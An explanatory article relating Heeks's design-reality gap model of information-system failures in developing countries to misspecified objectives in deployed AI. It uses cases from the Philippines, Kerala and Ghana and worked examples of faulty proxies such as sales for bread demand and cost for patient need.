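# Design-reality gaps as a source of misspecified objectives in deployed AI

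## What are a design-reality gap and a misspecified objective?

A design-reality gap is the mismatch between what a computer system's design assumes or requires and the conditions where people use it. The term comes from research on information systems in developing countries, a field called ICT4D (information and communication technologies for development). Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester used it to explain why so many projects failed or achieved little. The idea of a misspecified objective comes from artificial intelligence, where many systems predict, rank or maximise a quantity that their builders chose. The objective is misspecified when even pursuing that quantity perfectly would not give the people responsible for the system what they wanted from it.

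Design-reality gaps and misspecified objectives can occur together in transferred systems, which are designed or trained for one setting and deployed in another. Assumptions that held in the first setting may not hold in the second. The system's predictions may then get worse, or staff may be unable to act on them. The system may also do exactly what its builders trained it to do without serving a useful purpose.

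### The gap model

Heeks gave the standard statement of the model in a 2002 working paper, *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*. A journal version from the same year uses the term "design-actuality gap". In this model, a design for an information system describes an intended future, including what staff will record, on which machines, who will read the results and what they will do next. Designers bring elements of their own surroundings into the design, along with guesses about the users' skills, wishes and working day. The more the conditions where the system is deployed differ from those the design needs, the higher the risk of failure.

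*Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail* (Heeks, Mundy and Salazar, 1999), an earlier paper on hospitals, is more explicit that this picture belongs mostly to whichever group dominates the design process, whether technical staff, managers or clinicians. A gap can therefore arise between groups within the same hospital. The paper also explains that a gap is not in itself a fault, because a system that matched its surroundings exactly would change nothing, and organisations install systems to change something. More change brings more risk and may bring more benefit, though Heeks and colleagues see no necessary link between change and benefit.

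The model sorts outcomes into three categories. In a total failure, the system never goes into operation, or its users abandon it at once. In a partial failure, it runs but misses major goals or has serious unwanted effects. This category includes systems that work for a year or two and then collapse. In a success, most stakeholder groups reach their main goals without serious harm. These groups may disagree about what the main goal was, in which case they will also disagree about whether the system succeeded, as The Communication Initiative's *Digital Pulse* notes in its summary of the 2002 paper. The 1999 paper has a further category, replication failure, for a system that works in its pilot location but that nobody manages to repeat elsewhere. Estimates of how often each outcome occurs are rough.

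Gaps can arise along seven dimensions, known by the mnemonic ITPOSMO. Heeks and colleagues illustrate them with two health systems. ComputerLink connected 26 AIDS patients at home to one another and to an electronic encyclopaedia, and patients used it about 300 times each on average over six months. The second system was an expert system for coloscopy, an examination of the bowel, at a British hospital. Technical staff did most of the thinking behind it, and the hospital abandoned it at the pilot stage.

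| Dimension | ComputerLink | Coloscopy expert system |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Patients could look things up or ask each other, and so found what they needed | It produced statistics for which the hospital had little use |
| Technology | Basic PCs and existing network links | It needed more powerful equipment than the hospital had |
| Processes | It supported the ways in which patients already sought information and talked | It automated decisions that people were making |
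| Objectives and values | Patients got contact and information that they said they valued | Medical staff feared automation, and senior managers had other priorities |
| Staffing and skills | One project nurse from time to time; few new skills | Staff found it difficult to use |
| Management systems and structures | Existing health structures, with one nurse to monitor the system | Little gap |
| Other resources (money and time) | US$350 of equipment per patient, with access at any hour | Slow and costly to run |

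Both readings came after the outcome was known, which limits their value as evidence for the model, but they serve well enough as definitions. In ITPOSMO, the row on objectives and values compares what the design assumes people want with what they actually want. It does not cover the quantity that a program computes, which is what "objective" means in AI.

### Three typical gaps, and how assumptions get into a system

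Heeks identifies three situations where large gaps are especially likely. The first is the country gap, which arises when designers are physically or psychologically remote from the place of use. A design from a rich country may assume a steady electricity supply or trained analysts that a poorer country lacks. Heeks and colleagues warn that such contrasts are stereotypes and that equally large differences exist within industrialised countries, such as between health care in Beverly Hills and in South Central Los Angeles.

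A hard-soft gap is a gap between a rational design and a political, human workplace. The design assumes standard procedures, quantitative measurement and formal decisions, but the workplace is shaped by people, politics, emotions and culture, according to GSDRC, a research service on governance and development. One of the 1999 paper's examples comes from an intensive care unit in North America. The law required nurses to assess each patient and document the assessment within the first 90 minutes of a shift, and the unit's new computer system recorded when they typed it in. Nurses who came on shift to find a patient in crisis treated the patient first and did the paperwork later. Paper records had allowed this sensible habit, but the computer system did not, and some nurses coped by not using it.

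A private-public gap arises when a public body adopts a system built for private firms, because public bodies tend to have broader aims, older equipment and less freedom in managing staff. The British National Health Service had both this gap and a country gap under its Resource Management Initiative, which required hospitals to introduce nursing systems quickly. Most hospitals made small changes to products designed for the American private sector. Fewer than 30% of the hospitals ever got their systems fully operational.

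Part of the trouble was the care plan, a written scheme of nursing for each patient. The American software was designed with care planning as an integral part of nursing, but British nurses generally did not write care plans, because they took time and most care did not need them. The software would not work properly without the plans, so nurses had to write them, and the computerised system took up more of their time than the old practice had.

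In 1992, the French sociologist Madeleine Akrich introduced the word "inscription" for what happened here. Designers build a view of the world, including a view of the user, into the technical object. An inscription may be obvious, like a compulsory field on a form, or hidden, like a default setting that nobody remembers choosing. Users sometimes contribute to an inscription too. Heeks and colleagues describe a hospital, studied by the researcher Westrup, where the nurses themselves had made care planning a requirement of the new system. Their profession held that nurses plan care, and they had trouble separating this from what they actually did. Asking users will therefore not always reveal a gap.

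### A health information system in the Philippines

The 1999 paper's main example of a country gap is an aid-funded project to introduce a field health information system in the Philippines. According to the paper, which draws on a 1995 article by Jayasuriya, the project followed a Western model that assumed skilled programmers and project managers, sound technological infrastructure and demand for the kinds of output that an American health organisation uses. The Philippines had none of these, and the system failed.

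*The Field Health Services Information System* (Sta. Maria, 1993) is a much longer case study from the project's own side, which the Philippine Department of Health published with help from USAID, the American aid agency. It very probably describes the same system, but this is an inference from the matching name, funding source and faults.

Under the old reporting system, a village health station prepared 71 reports, and its midwife had to set aside three or four days each month for them. The World Health Organization sketched a replacement in 1987, USAID paid for its development from 1988, and the new system covered the whole country by April 1990.

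In the paper half of the new system, midwives kept a list of clients for each health programme, showing who was due for which service, and ticked a box on a form whenever they provided one. Midwives who tried this out in the province of Laguna found it workable. Midwives later began carrying the heavy lists on their rounds, and stories spread of them saving the lists from fires, floods and capsized boats.

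The other half was to be electronic. Provincial offices would type in the forms and send back printed tables for managers to use. The Laguna trial had not included any computers. The Department's computing unit, which had never developed a large system, allowed three months for the software; it took fourteen, plus another three to six to fix errors. Midwives had been sending in forms for nine months before the first version reached the provinces. Users found that the tables contained wrong formulas and columns whose purpose nobody could see. Programme managers shared the blame, because they had sent stand-ins to the workshops meant to settle what information they needed. Every province had computer breakdowns, and in one the machines were out of order for eight months of a year. No province had an established post for a computer operator.

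These faults fall under technology, staffing and skills, management, and information. They closely match the missing conditions in the 1999 paper, but the verdicts differ. Sta. Maria considers the system "sound" for its environment and reports that it was the only public health information system operating nationwide. Sponsors have reasons to be generous, although this one is candid about the faults. On the gap model's three-way scale, partial failure seems a fairer description than plain failure, because the paper-based half of the system fitted the midwives' work and survived, and the gap lay almost entirely in the computers. Conditions also changed after the design was finished. A 1991 law transferred health services from the Department to local governments, so the system's main users became people it had not been designed for.

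### Goals, objectives and proxies

The Philippine system collected and printed figures. A system that learns from figures, or acts to increase one of them, can fail in another way, which takes four terms to describe.

Suppose a supermarket chain wants each shop to stock as much bread as customers wish to buy. This is the intended goal, which is what the people responsible for a system want it to achieve. Nobody can directly observe how much bread customers wish to buy, but the tills record sales, so the chain trains a program to predict tomorrow's sales in each shop and orders that number of loaves. Predicting sales is the program's objective, which is what its builders actually build or train it to predict, rank or maximise. Sales are a proxy, a measurable quantity that replaces the intended goal in the objective.

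Let D be the number of loaves that customers want on a given day and S the number on the shelf. The till then records

sales = min(D, S),

the smaller of the two. In the suburb where the chain developed the program, deliveries are ample and S is larger than D on nearly every day. Sales equal demand, and the proxy is a good one. The chain then installs the program in a town that the delivery lorry reaches half empty. Customers want 100 loaves, 60 arrive, and the till records 60. A program that predicts sales perfectly will predict 60. The chain orders 60, and 40 loaves that people wanted are missing again the next day. They will still be missing after deliveries improve, because the orders stay where they are.

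The program makes no error by its own measure, but its objective is misspecified, meaning that even pursuing it perfectly does not serve the intended goal in the setting of use. The setting is part of the definition because the same objective was good in the suburb. A design-reality gap is one of several sources of misspecification. An objective can also be wrong from the start, in the setting its builders wrote it for.

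### What can go wrong after a move

If the chain had sent its program to a seaside resort with reliable deliveries, the result would have been a prediction gap, which is a loss of accuracy in a new setting where the objective is still right. Sales there do equal demand, but the program wasn't trained on hot August weekends, so it forecasts badly until someone retrains it on local sales.

A use gap is a failure that occurs because people cannot or do not use a system as its design assumed. For example, the forecast may be excellent, but the shop manager may have no authority to change the order. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on assessments of AI systems in the Global South, observes that a landslide prediction model is only as useful as the state's ability to get a warning from a dashboard to a village and to rescue people once it arrives. Legara, Jose and Martinez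 (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe two systems in a large public school system, one that estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs and one that looks for signs of learning difficulty in recordings of their reading. Both reached a technically viable stage, but neither has gone beyond limited use. An early model for the first was ready within two months, but extending data collection to more schools took over six more months because each site had to approve it. The project also faced the question of where to refer the children the system identified. Use gaps like this usually occur alongside other problems. In this case, the team also had doubts about whether its photographs represented the country's pupils, which is a concern about prediction.

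A misspecified objective differs from the other two problems in that the intended goal would not be served even if the system's predictions were perfect and everybody acted on them as the designers assumed. The objective passes this test in the cases of the resort and the powerless manager, but fails it in the town with the half-empty lorry. The distinction matters because the usual remedy for a model that performs badly in a new place is to retrain it on local data. In the town, retraining would make the sales forecasts more accurate but leave the shelves as bare as before. It would also remove the poor forecasts, which were the only visible symptom that might have led somebody to look further.

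The intensive care software had the beginnings of the same problem, though it involved no AI. It used the time when a nurse typed an entry as a proxy for when care was given. The two match on a quiet shift, but when a patient is in crisis, the nurse with the best record is the one who went to the keyboard first. Nothing in the system maximised this measure, but a program or manager that did would have rewarded that nurse over one who treated the patient first. Heeks and colleagues class the case as a gap in processes and objectives, and reading it as a faulty proxy is an inference from their description.

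Within ICT4D, Masiero (2012), in *Design-intentionality gaps*, separates interaction failure, where the intended users do not use a system, from expectation failure, where the system does not deliver what a group of stakeholders expected. Masiero argues that Heeks's model works properly for interaction failure, which is close to a use gap. A misspecified objective would normally appear as an expectation failure, where a finished system is used daily but still disappoints people. Inaccurate predictions can disappoint them just as much.

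### How far the two literatures have met

Research on AI in public services has begun to cite Heeks. Legara and colleagues refer to his 2002 work on design-reality gaps and then propose five dimensions of their own for judging whether an institution is ready for a particular AI system: institutional and operational compatibility, maturity of the data arrangements, capacity for human oversight, financial sustainability, and regulatory readiness. These dimensions are meant to assess the receiving institution, and none of them covers whether the model predicts the right thing.

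Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to connecting design-reality gaps with misspecified objectives in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*. They interviewed 26 researchers who build AI for social causes and reviewed earlier work, including ICT4D studies of the misalignment between system designs and real contexts. Their review also describes an analysis of 774 AI cases by Saxena and colleagues, who trace many failures to a flawed formulation of the problem rather than to technical mistakes. Deciding what a model should predict is part of formulating the problem, so the review covers both ideas, but it doesn't explicitly connect them. Mirbabaie, an information systems researcher at Bamberg, makes a similar connection from a different starting point, turning a 1977 socio-technical framework into a diagnostic tool for AI failures.

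Researchers who use ITPOSMO still apply it to conventional software. In *Design-Reality Gap Analysis of Health Information Systems Failure*, Makumbani and Tsibolane (2024) went through the seven dimensions with eight staff members at a South African public hospital whose patient record system had collapsed. They rated the gap in skills as high because nobody at the hospital could maintain the Linux server after the supplier's contract expired. They rated the gap in objectives as low because the system had served the purpose staff wanted.

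Nobody appears to have used the seven dimensions to examine what an AI system is trained to predict or maximise, though this is hard to establish and an exception may well exist. For now, the claim that design-reality gaps produce misspecified objectives is an inference from two separate bodies of work. A misspecified objective also need not appear as a gap under "objectives" in Heeks's list. People in the suburb and in the town with the half-empty lorry want the same thing from their shops. An analyst using the seven dimensions would therefore rate the gap in objectives as low, as Makumbani and Tsibolane did, and would record the missing loaves under other resources, even though the missing loaves made the objective wrong.

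## How well does the gap model explain failed systems?

Heeks devised the gap model for conventional information systems, so anyone who applies it to AI needs to know how well it explains failures in those systems. Its central claim, that a larger gap between a design and the conditions of use brings a higher risk of failure, is testable. Most writing on the subject starts from the simpler claim that the great majority of such projects fail, but the percentages behind it are much less reliable than their wide use suggests.

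### How many projects fail?

The most quoted figures are 35% total failures, 50% partial failures and 15% successes among e-government projects in developing countries. E-government means computer systems for public administration and public services. The figures go back to Heeks's *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), and later works such as *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) repeat them. In *The Origins of Failure* (2016), Masiero describes them as survey data and cautions that such data depend on their time and place.

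Five years earlier, the workshop report *Information Technology, Government and Development* (Heeks, 1998) offered a rougher figure, a "guesstimate" that up to 80% of public sector IT applications are failures. The abstract of Heeks's talk, printed in the same report, puts it at "quite possibly at least 80%". Neither version refers only to developing countries. The later total of 85% is close enough to suggest that the guess influenced it, though this is an inference. In the 2002 working paper, Heeks wrote that nobody knows for certain what proportion of projects falls into each category.

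Similar percentages have since spread without that caution. An article in The Conversation gives 30% total failures, 50–60% partial failures and fewer than 20% successes for digital government projects in general, not only those in developing countries. Peixoto, a governance specialist at the World Bank, attributes the success figure to the Bank's 2016 *Digital Dividends* report. Yet the Bank's own projects look much better. In *Has e-government improved governance?*, a World Bank blog post about the same report, Zahid Hasnain writes that almost a third of roughly 530 e-government projects over twenty years were unsatisfactory.

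The World Bank rated those projects itself, and it may have been lenient because it had funded them. How failure is defined probably explains more of the difference between one third and 85%. Heeks counts any system with significant undesirable outcomes as at least a partial failure, and few large projects avoid such outcomes.

Failure rates could support the gap model if they showed that projects fail more often where designers are remote from users. *Towards design of citizen centric e-government projects in developing country context* (Kyakulumbye, Pather and Jantjies, 2019) cites the 2018 Chaos Report, which classed 30% of IT projects worldwide as successful, 52% as "challenged" and 19% as failed. The report's criteria include budgets and deadlines, which Heeks's categories do not mention, so these figures do not allow a comparison on common terms. Disappointing projects are evidently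 common everywhere, but it remains unknown how much more common they are in developing countries.

### Evidence from finished projects

The evidence for the model consists mostly of single cases that researchers explained after they knew the outcome. *Causes of E-Government Success and Failure* (Heeks, 2003) tests the model on six case studies from South Asia, Southern Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East. These cases can show that the model is usable, but they are weak evidence that it is right, because its seven dimensions are so broad that an analyst looking back at a failed project will nearly always find a gap in at least one.

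A large literature review has the same limitation. In *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries*, Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka (2021) identified 18 causal factors from 64 studies and divided them into 181 root causes. Inadequate work on a system's requirements had the most root causes (22), followed by inadequate project management (19) and missing or incomplete features (16). In one example, a student information system at the Uganda Management Institute failed because an analyst had left vital finance features out of the requirements document.

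These counts show how many different causes the literature names, not how often each one makes a project fail. For each factor, Nyansiro and colleagues drew a diagram with a branch for each of Heeks's seven dimensions and placed every root cause on one of them. The result is a useful checklist, but it does not test the model, because they would have placed a cause on a branch even if it were unrelated to a design-reality gap.

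To test the gap model properly, researchers would have to rate the gaps in many projects before launch and later compare the ratings with the outcomes. The closest study to this may be *Minding the Design Reality Gap* (Ayoung and Abbott, 2021), which looked at eight telecentres, public rooms with computers and internet access, in Ghana's Upper East Region. The government had opened all eight between 2005 and 2009 using the same blueprint, but by the time of the study five had closed and three were still operating. The centres are promising for a test because they shared a design while local conditions could differ.

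Users, managers and district officials scored each of the seven dimensions from 0 to 10, and the researchers added their own scores. The average total was 44.8 out of 70. On a scale adapted from Heeks, a total between 43 and 56 means a project "may well fail" unless somebody closes the gaps. Ayoung and Abbott concluded that the initiative was a partial failure.

The study did not report separate totals for open and closed centres, which are needed to assess the model. Adding up the individual ratings in its appendix gives totals of 45 to 49 for the eight officials and 42 to 47 for the eleven managers. If each official was rating the centre in his or her own district, as seems likely, the scores barely differ between working and closed centres. This is partly because a score of 10 stood for "the most likely cause of failure", so people were judging what had gone wrong as well as how far reality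 lay from the design.

The interviews are more informative than the scores. Three of the closed centres had lost their electricity over unpaid bills. The only fully operational centre was the only one whose manager was on the district assembly's payroll. The blueprint had assumed that districts could staff and maintain the centres, so the model fits well with the survival of a centre where that assumption held, although this is only one case.

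Across many more projects, the World Bank found that its e-government projects did better in countries with better government institutions, even after adjusting for income. This would follow from the gap model if most designs assume competent institutions, but it would also follow if well-run governments simply run their projects well. The Bank measured the quality of institutions and not the size of any gap, so its data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

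### Ration cards in Kerala

Masiero examines one case in more depth, the Public Distribution System in the southern Indian state of Kerala. Through this system, the Indian government sells rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene to poor households at heavily subsidised prices. Households need a ration card to buy these goods. The shop owner stamps the card at every purchase, and the family has to apply for a new one when the pages are full, the family moves house, or somebody joins or leaves the household.

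Under the paper system, people applied at a regional supply office. Every application in the state then went to a single Rationing Inspector's office in the capital, Trivandrum, which had few staff and no clear procedures. Decisions could take many months, and rejections often came without a reason. In August 2010 an estimated 600,000 applications were pending, leaving as many households without access to subsidised food.

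The state launched its Ration Card Management System the following month. The Kerala branch of the National Informatics Centre, a government IT body, had designed it to computerise the whole process. Citizens would apply online, usually at one of the state's telecentres. The applications would go electronically to the Rationing Inspector, and the regional offices would print the new cards from a state-wide database.

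During fieldwork between November 2011 and September 2012, Masiero carried out 126 in-depth interviews with people who governed the food programme, designed and installed its software, or depended on it. She also studied documents and observed the system in use in offices, telecentres and ration shops. The system was doing well by the usual measures. Every telecentre she visited reported that ration card applications were among its most requested services, and the online process had almost entirely replaced paper.

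But the cards still came late. Applicants told her that applying had become quicker, but the wait was as long and the result as uncertain as before. The computer gave them a receipt with an expected delivery date, which the office often missed. The designers had concentrated on the application stage and done very little about the Inspector's office, where the delay arose. Guidelines for computerising the office existed, but its staff hardly followed them. They had received no IT training and were unfamiliar with the software.

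A faster application could not help. Suppose the central office can decide 1,000 applications a day and 1,200 arrive. The backlog then grows by 200 a day, however quickly citizens fill in the form, and it grows faster if the easier form encourages more people to apply.

Masiero calls this an expectation failure. Lyytinen, an information systems researcher, added the term in 1988 to a classification he and Hirschheim had drawn up the year before. Their earlier types were correspondence failure, where a system does not meet its specification; process failure, where developers cannot turn the design into a working system; and interaction failure, where people do not use the system. None of these fits Kerala's system, which was complete and which people used every day.

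No government survey of the results was available when Masiero wrote, so her evidence that delays continued comes from interviews and observation. She had no count of the backlog before and after. Users across the state gave similar accounts, and she found a plausible explanation for the delays when she visited the Inspector's office. By then the state was replacing the system with biometric identification.

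Other widely used systems have disappointed in a similar way. Governments introduced electronic tax filing partly to reduce contact between firms and tax officials, who might ask for bribes. According to the World Bank, surveys of firms in Europe and Central Asia show that electronic filing did not, on average, reduce visits from officials.

### Why the designers left the bottleneck alone

Masiero places the Kerala gap in Heeks's dimension of objectives and values. Stakeholders wanted cards sooner, but the design did not serve that purpose. She objects that the model identifies the gap without explaining how it arose. She therefore proposes supplementing Heeks's dimensions with seven classes of root cause: informational, technological, financial, organisational, cultural, historical and institutional. An analyst forms a hypothesis for each class, checks it against the evidence, and then traces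 how the causes supported by the evidence affected one another.

| Class of cause | Hypothesis for Kerala | What Masiero found |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | The designers did not know where applications got stuck | Unlikely: they worked closely with the department that contains the Inspector's office |
| Technological | The state lacked the tools or skills to automate the office | Unlikely: the software is fairly simple, and less technologically advanced states already had it |
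| Financial | The state could not afford it | Unlikely: it would have cost no more than other systems that the state bought at the time |
| Organisational | Automating a back office brought little political reward | Supported: the launch came shortly before the 2011 state elections |
| Cultural | People in Kerala expect to deal directly with politics and government | Supported, as a reason to favour the part that citizens see |
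| Historical | A long tradition of left-wing politics and civic movements made that part more attractive | Supported, as background to the political choice |
| Institutional | Staff in the office resisted new practices | Present, but more a reflection of the surroundings than a separate cause |

Each of the surviving causes led to the next. Kerala's political history had made citizens active and demanding, and the food programme was a major election issue. A government about to face voters had good reason to replace the queues at the supply offices with friendly telecentres, which would have been far more visible than faster work in an office no voter entered.

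Masiero has good grounds for doubting that the designers were ignorant of the bottleneck, since their offices were close to the department's and the two organisations built the system together. Her evidence for the electoral motive is weaker. She relies on the timing of the launch and the general character of politics in Kerala, and quotes no official who admits to the motive. Another possible explanation is that the project team began with the public part because it was easier and meant to finish the rest later. The cultural and historical causes are even harder to check by studying one state, because a researcher would need to see what states with a different history built.

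Even so, the case weakens an assumption that the gap model makes easy, that designers get things wrong because they do not know the place. Designers who know it well may still build the wrong thing if they are rewarded for it. This suggests that an AI system's objective can be wrong because of incentives as well as ignorance. If Kerala had installed a program to maximise the number of applications received online, it would have scored very well while households kept waiting for their cards. More information about the setting would not have corrected this objective, because the people who chose it could already have known about the delay.

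Incentives also appear in the other evidence. An official in Ghana told Ayoung and Abbott that politicians had used their influence to bring new telecentres to constituencies that already had one, rather than to needier places. The World Bank observes that officials in patronage-based bureaucracies resist automation because it reduces their discretion and opportunities for petty corruption. The University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* asks why projects still fail "when we've known for so long why they fail." If ignorance were the main cause, decades of published case studies should have prevented more of these failures.

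This calls for a different remedy. Masiero suggests that the state should have computerised the Inspector's office while campaigning to persuade the public that this mattered, so that politicians could defend the work at an election.

### Objections to the model

The model's most obvious weakness is hindsight, because successful projects also have gaps but few people look for them. Analysts can, however, apply the model before a project ends. Heeks's 2003 paper includes a step-by-step guide to finding risks in a project, and researchers in Ethiopia have assessed a system partway through. Masiero's procedure also gives some protection against hindsight, since she set out seven hypotheses and the evidence went against three of them. But she already knew that the system had disappointed people when she wrote them.

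Whether a system counts as a failure may also depend on when it is judged. The Manchester briefing classes the British health service's £12.4 billion computer programme as a partial failure, but adds that people might consider it a success three, five or ten years later. Ayoung and Abbott similarly object that the gap model gives a static picture and leaves out the process that led to it. Masiero tries to describe that process with causal chains.

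Another objection is that the model allows for only one designer and one user. Ayoung and Abbott found that the telecentres' users had their own idea of what the design should have been, and that the method could not account for a second design alongside the official one. Averages can hide such differences. In the Ghanaian ratings for objectives and values, officials put the gap at 7.1, while users and managers both put it at 5.6. Heeks is aware of the difficulty, and the study questions published in Heeks's *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* include whether a project has just one design and just one reality.

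An analyst can meet this objection by repeating the comparison for each group. In Kerala the design was far from what applicants wanted and, if Masiero is right about the elections, quite close to what the government wanted. Each gap then has to be tied to a particular group, and someone has to decide whose wishes count. Critics concerned with power take this problem much further. Kyakulumbye and colleagues began to separate groups in this way in Uganda, where they compared e-government policymakers' plans with citizens' aspirations in a health setting and found a "glaring" gap.

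The model is also more useful for identifying obstacles than for identifying the forces that overcome them, as Ayoung and Abbott note, citing Heeks's own later writing. A project with a determined sponsor may succeed despite a large gap. Political commitment probably helped Kerala put its online applications into use across the state, even as it drew attention away from the office where they piled up.

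Finally, a system with no gap would change nothing, yet the rating scale used in Ghana gives its best forecast, that a project "may well succeed", to totals between 0 and 14. The usual reply is that the scale measures risk, not value, and managers must decide how much risk a change is worth. Heeks had already recommended in 1998 that managers keep the gap manageable by "freezing" one or more dimensions, or leaving them as they are.

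Kerala shows the limits of that advice. Its system changed little in the Inspector's office, so the gaps in processes and skills there were smaller than an ambitious design would have created. Issuing the cards faster would have required new procedures and trained staff, which would have raised the risk of outright failure. A single total across seven dimensions hides this trade-off, because a project can get a low gap score by avoiding the one change its users needed.

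## When does a gap make the objective wrong?

Whether a design-reality gap makes an AI system's objective wrong depends on how the gap affects the relationship between the proxy the system pursues and the intended goal. A large gap can therefore leave the objective sound, even though a small one can sometimes make it useless. We can use some notation to state this precisely and to explain why retraining on local data only sometimes helps.

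### The retraining test

A policy is a rule for acting, such as how many loaves to order or which patients to refer. In a given setting, V is how well a policy serves the intended goal on average, g is the policy that serves the goal best, p is the policy that scores best on the proxy, and d is the policy that the deployed system actually follows. The objective is sound in that setting if V(p) is equal or close to V(g), and misspecified if V(p) is well below V(g). These values depend on the setting, so an objective can be sound where its designers checked it but misspecified elsewhere.

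A proxy may correlate with the goal in a reference setting and still be the wrong objective because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the policy that maximises one may not maximise the other. The correlation is based on outcomes that people have already observed, and a policy brings about new ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an objective is misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the goal. Nearly every practical proxy would fail that test somewhere, so the looser definition is more useful to somebody deciding whether to deploy one.

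The system's total shortfall splits into two parts:

V(g) − V(d) = [V(g) − V(p)] + [V(p) − V(d)]

The first bracket is the loss from having the wrong objective, and the second is the loss from pursuing that objective imperfectly. Retraining on local records of the same proxy brings d closer to p, which can reduce the second loss to zero. It cannot change the first, because neither g nor p depends on the training data. Retraining can therefore repair a prediction gap but not a misspecified objective. This split is an inference from the definitions, not a published theorem.

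People can check whether the first bracket is small by imagining perfect predictions that everybody acts on, as in the first section. To do this, they need evidence about the goal that does not come from the proxy, such as a doctor's examination of a sample of patients. Accuracy figures cannot provide this evidence because they only compare the system's forecasts with the proxy.

### A referral tool that ranks patients by cost

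Suppose a clinic has one free place in a programme of extra nursing care and wants to give it to the patient with the greatest need. Its referral tool comes from a city where everybody can easily see a doctor. The tool predicts how much each patient's care will cost next year and refers the most expensive patient. Let

cost = need × access,

where access is 1 for a patient who gets all the care that he or she needs. In the city access is 1 for everybody, so cost equals need and the tool refers the right person.

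The clinic is in a district where some patients live far from any doctor. Ruth has a need of 8 but only half the usual access to care, so her care will cost 4. Daniel has a need of 6 and full access, so his will cost 6.

| | Need | Access | Actual cost | Forecast by the city's model | Forecast after local retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Daniel | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

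A perfect cost predictor refers Daniel, although Ruth is sicker. More local cost data will not help, because patients like Ruth will cost little in the new records too. Retraining may even do harm. If the city's model uses only patients' medical conditions, it will forecast a cost of 8 for Ruth, which is badly wrong but leads the clinic to refer the right patient. Retraining corrects the forecast, and the clinic then refers Daniel instead. In the notation above, the second bracket was −2 before retraining, which cancelled a loss of 2 in the first.

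The clinic could correct the objective by dividing each cost by the patient's access, which gives 8 for Ruth, or by training the tool on a direct measure of need. Both require information missing from the cost records.

For a tool that ranks people, a gap makes the objective wrong only if it affects some of them more than others. If everybody in the district had half the usual access, Ruth's care would cost 4 and Daniel's 3. The city's forecasts would be double the actual costs, but Ruth would still come first. Whether a gap matters also depends partly on how people use the output. If the clinic instead referred everybody whose cost exceeded 5, the same gap would make the objective wrong, because neither Ruth nor Daniel would get a place.

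### Which differences between settings matter

To tell which gaps break a proxy, an analyst needs to know what causes what, which counting or scoring the gaps does not reveal. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, offer a way to write this knowledge down. They ask when the result of an experiment in one population holds in another where nobody can repeat the experiment, a property they call transportability. An analyst draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. The analyst assumes that the mechanisms of unmarked variables are the same in both.

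Suppose a trial in Los Angeles finds that a treatment helps 10% of younger people and 30% of older people. Half the population there is older, so the average effect is 20%. If three quarters of New Yorkers are older and each age group responds as it does in Los Angeles, the effect in New York is 25%. In general,

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z),

where z is the age group, the sum runs over all age groups, the asterisk stands for New York, and do(x) means that somebody gives the treatment deliberately.

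Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the researchers recorded only language proficiency, not age. Proficiency correlates with age but has no effect of its own on the result. Suppose proficiency scores differ between the cities. If this is because New Yorkers learn the language younger, while the mix of ages is the same, the Los Angeles average applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the average may need adjusting. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the right calculation depends on why the scores differ.

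The same reasoning explains why cost data cannot fix the referral tool, although Pearl and Bareinboim do not discuss AI objectives and applying their work here is an inference. In the tool's diagram, arrows run from need and from access to cost. If the district differs from the city only in how sick people are, the marker goes on need, and cost still ranks patients correctly. If the district differs in access, a cost of 4 could come from a need of 4 with full access or a need of 8 with half access, and no quantity of cost records can distinguish the two.

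Pearl and Bareinboim assume that scientists already know which mechanisms the two places share, which is the hardest knowledge to get. They admit that this is more demanding than drawing a diagram for one place. A cautious analyst who puts a marker on every variable cannot apply any findings from one place to the other. Designers far from the place of use may leave out a marker because they have never thought about the difference.

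### When past decisions shape the records

A proxy can also mislead because people have already acted on the cases in the data. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency. They mainly study whether language models deal with it when writing prediction software, but their account applies to any system that learns from records of past decisions.

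Child welfare staff decide which reports about children to investigate. They want to know how likely a child is to come to harm if they do nothing. Let X be the recorded facts about a child, Y the recorded outcome, and Y(0) the outcome the child would have had without intervention. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome for children with those facts, but the staff need E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome for the same children without intervention.

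The two can put families in opposite orders. Suppose that among families of type 1, 60% of children would come to harm without help and 10% with it, and that staff have helped in 80% of cases. The recorded rate of harm is then

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

Among type 2 families, 30% would come to harm without help and 10% with it, but staff have helped in only 10% of cases, so the recorded rate of harm is 28%. A model that predicts recorded outcomes perfectly will rate type 2 as the greater risk, and staff who follow it will turn away the families they have helped most.

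An agency with the same families but very few staff might help in only 5% of cases of either type. Its recorded rates would be 57.5% and 29%, which puts the families in the right order. Predicting recorded outcomes is therefore a sound objective there but a misspecified one at the well-staffed agency. Comparing the two populations would show no difference, because the gap lies in what the agencies do.

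Zhang and Coston describe a remedy, which is to train only on cases where nobody intervened. If T = 0 marks these cases, then

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

For this to hold, the recorded facts must capture everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The records must also include untreated cases of every kind that staff need predictions for. Zhang and Coston assume both conditions, and both are easy to doubt in practice. An experienced social worker may react to something in a caller's voice that nobody records. If an agency always intervenes when a baby has a broken bone, it has no record of what happens to such babies without intervention.

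The supermarket program from the first section fails on the second condition. Past deliveries limited the sales that the tills could record. The chain might try training only on days when bread was left over, but the town with the half-empty lorry had no such days.

The remedy also does not fix other faults in the recorded outcome. Zhang and Coston treat proxy outcomes as a separate problem. Their example is a widely deployed health algorithm that, like the referral tool, used spending as a proxy for need.

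### What the objective leaves out

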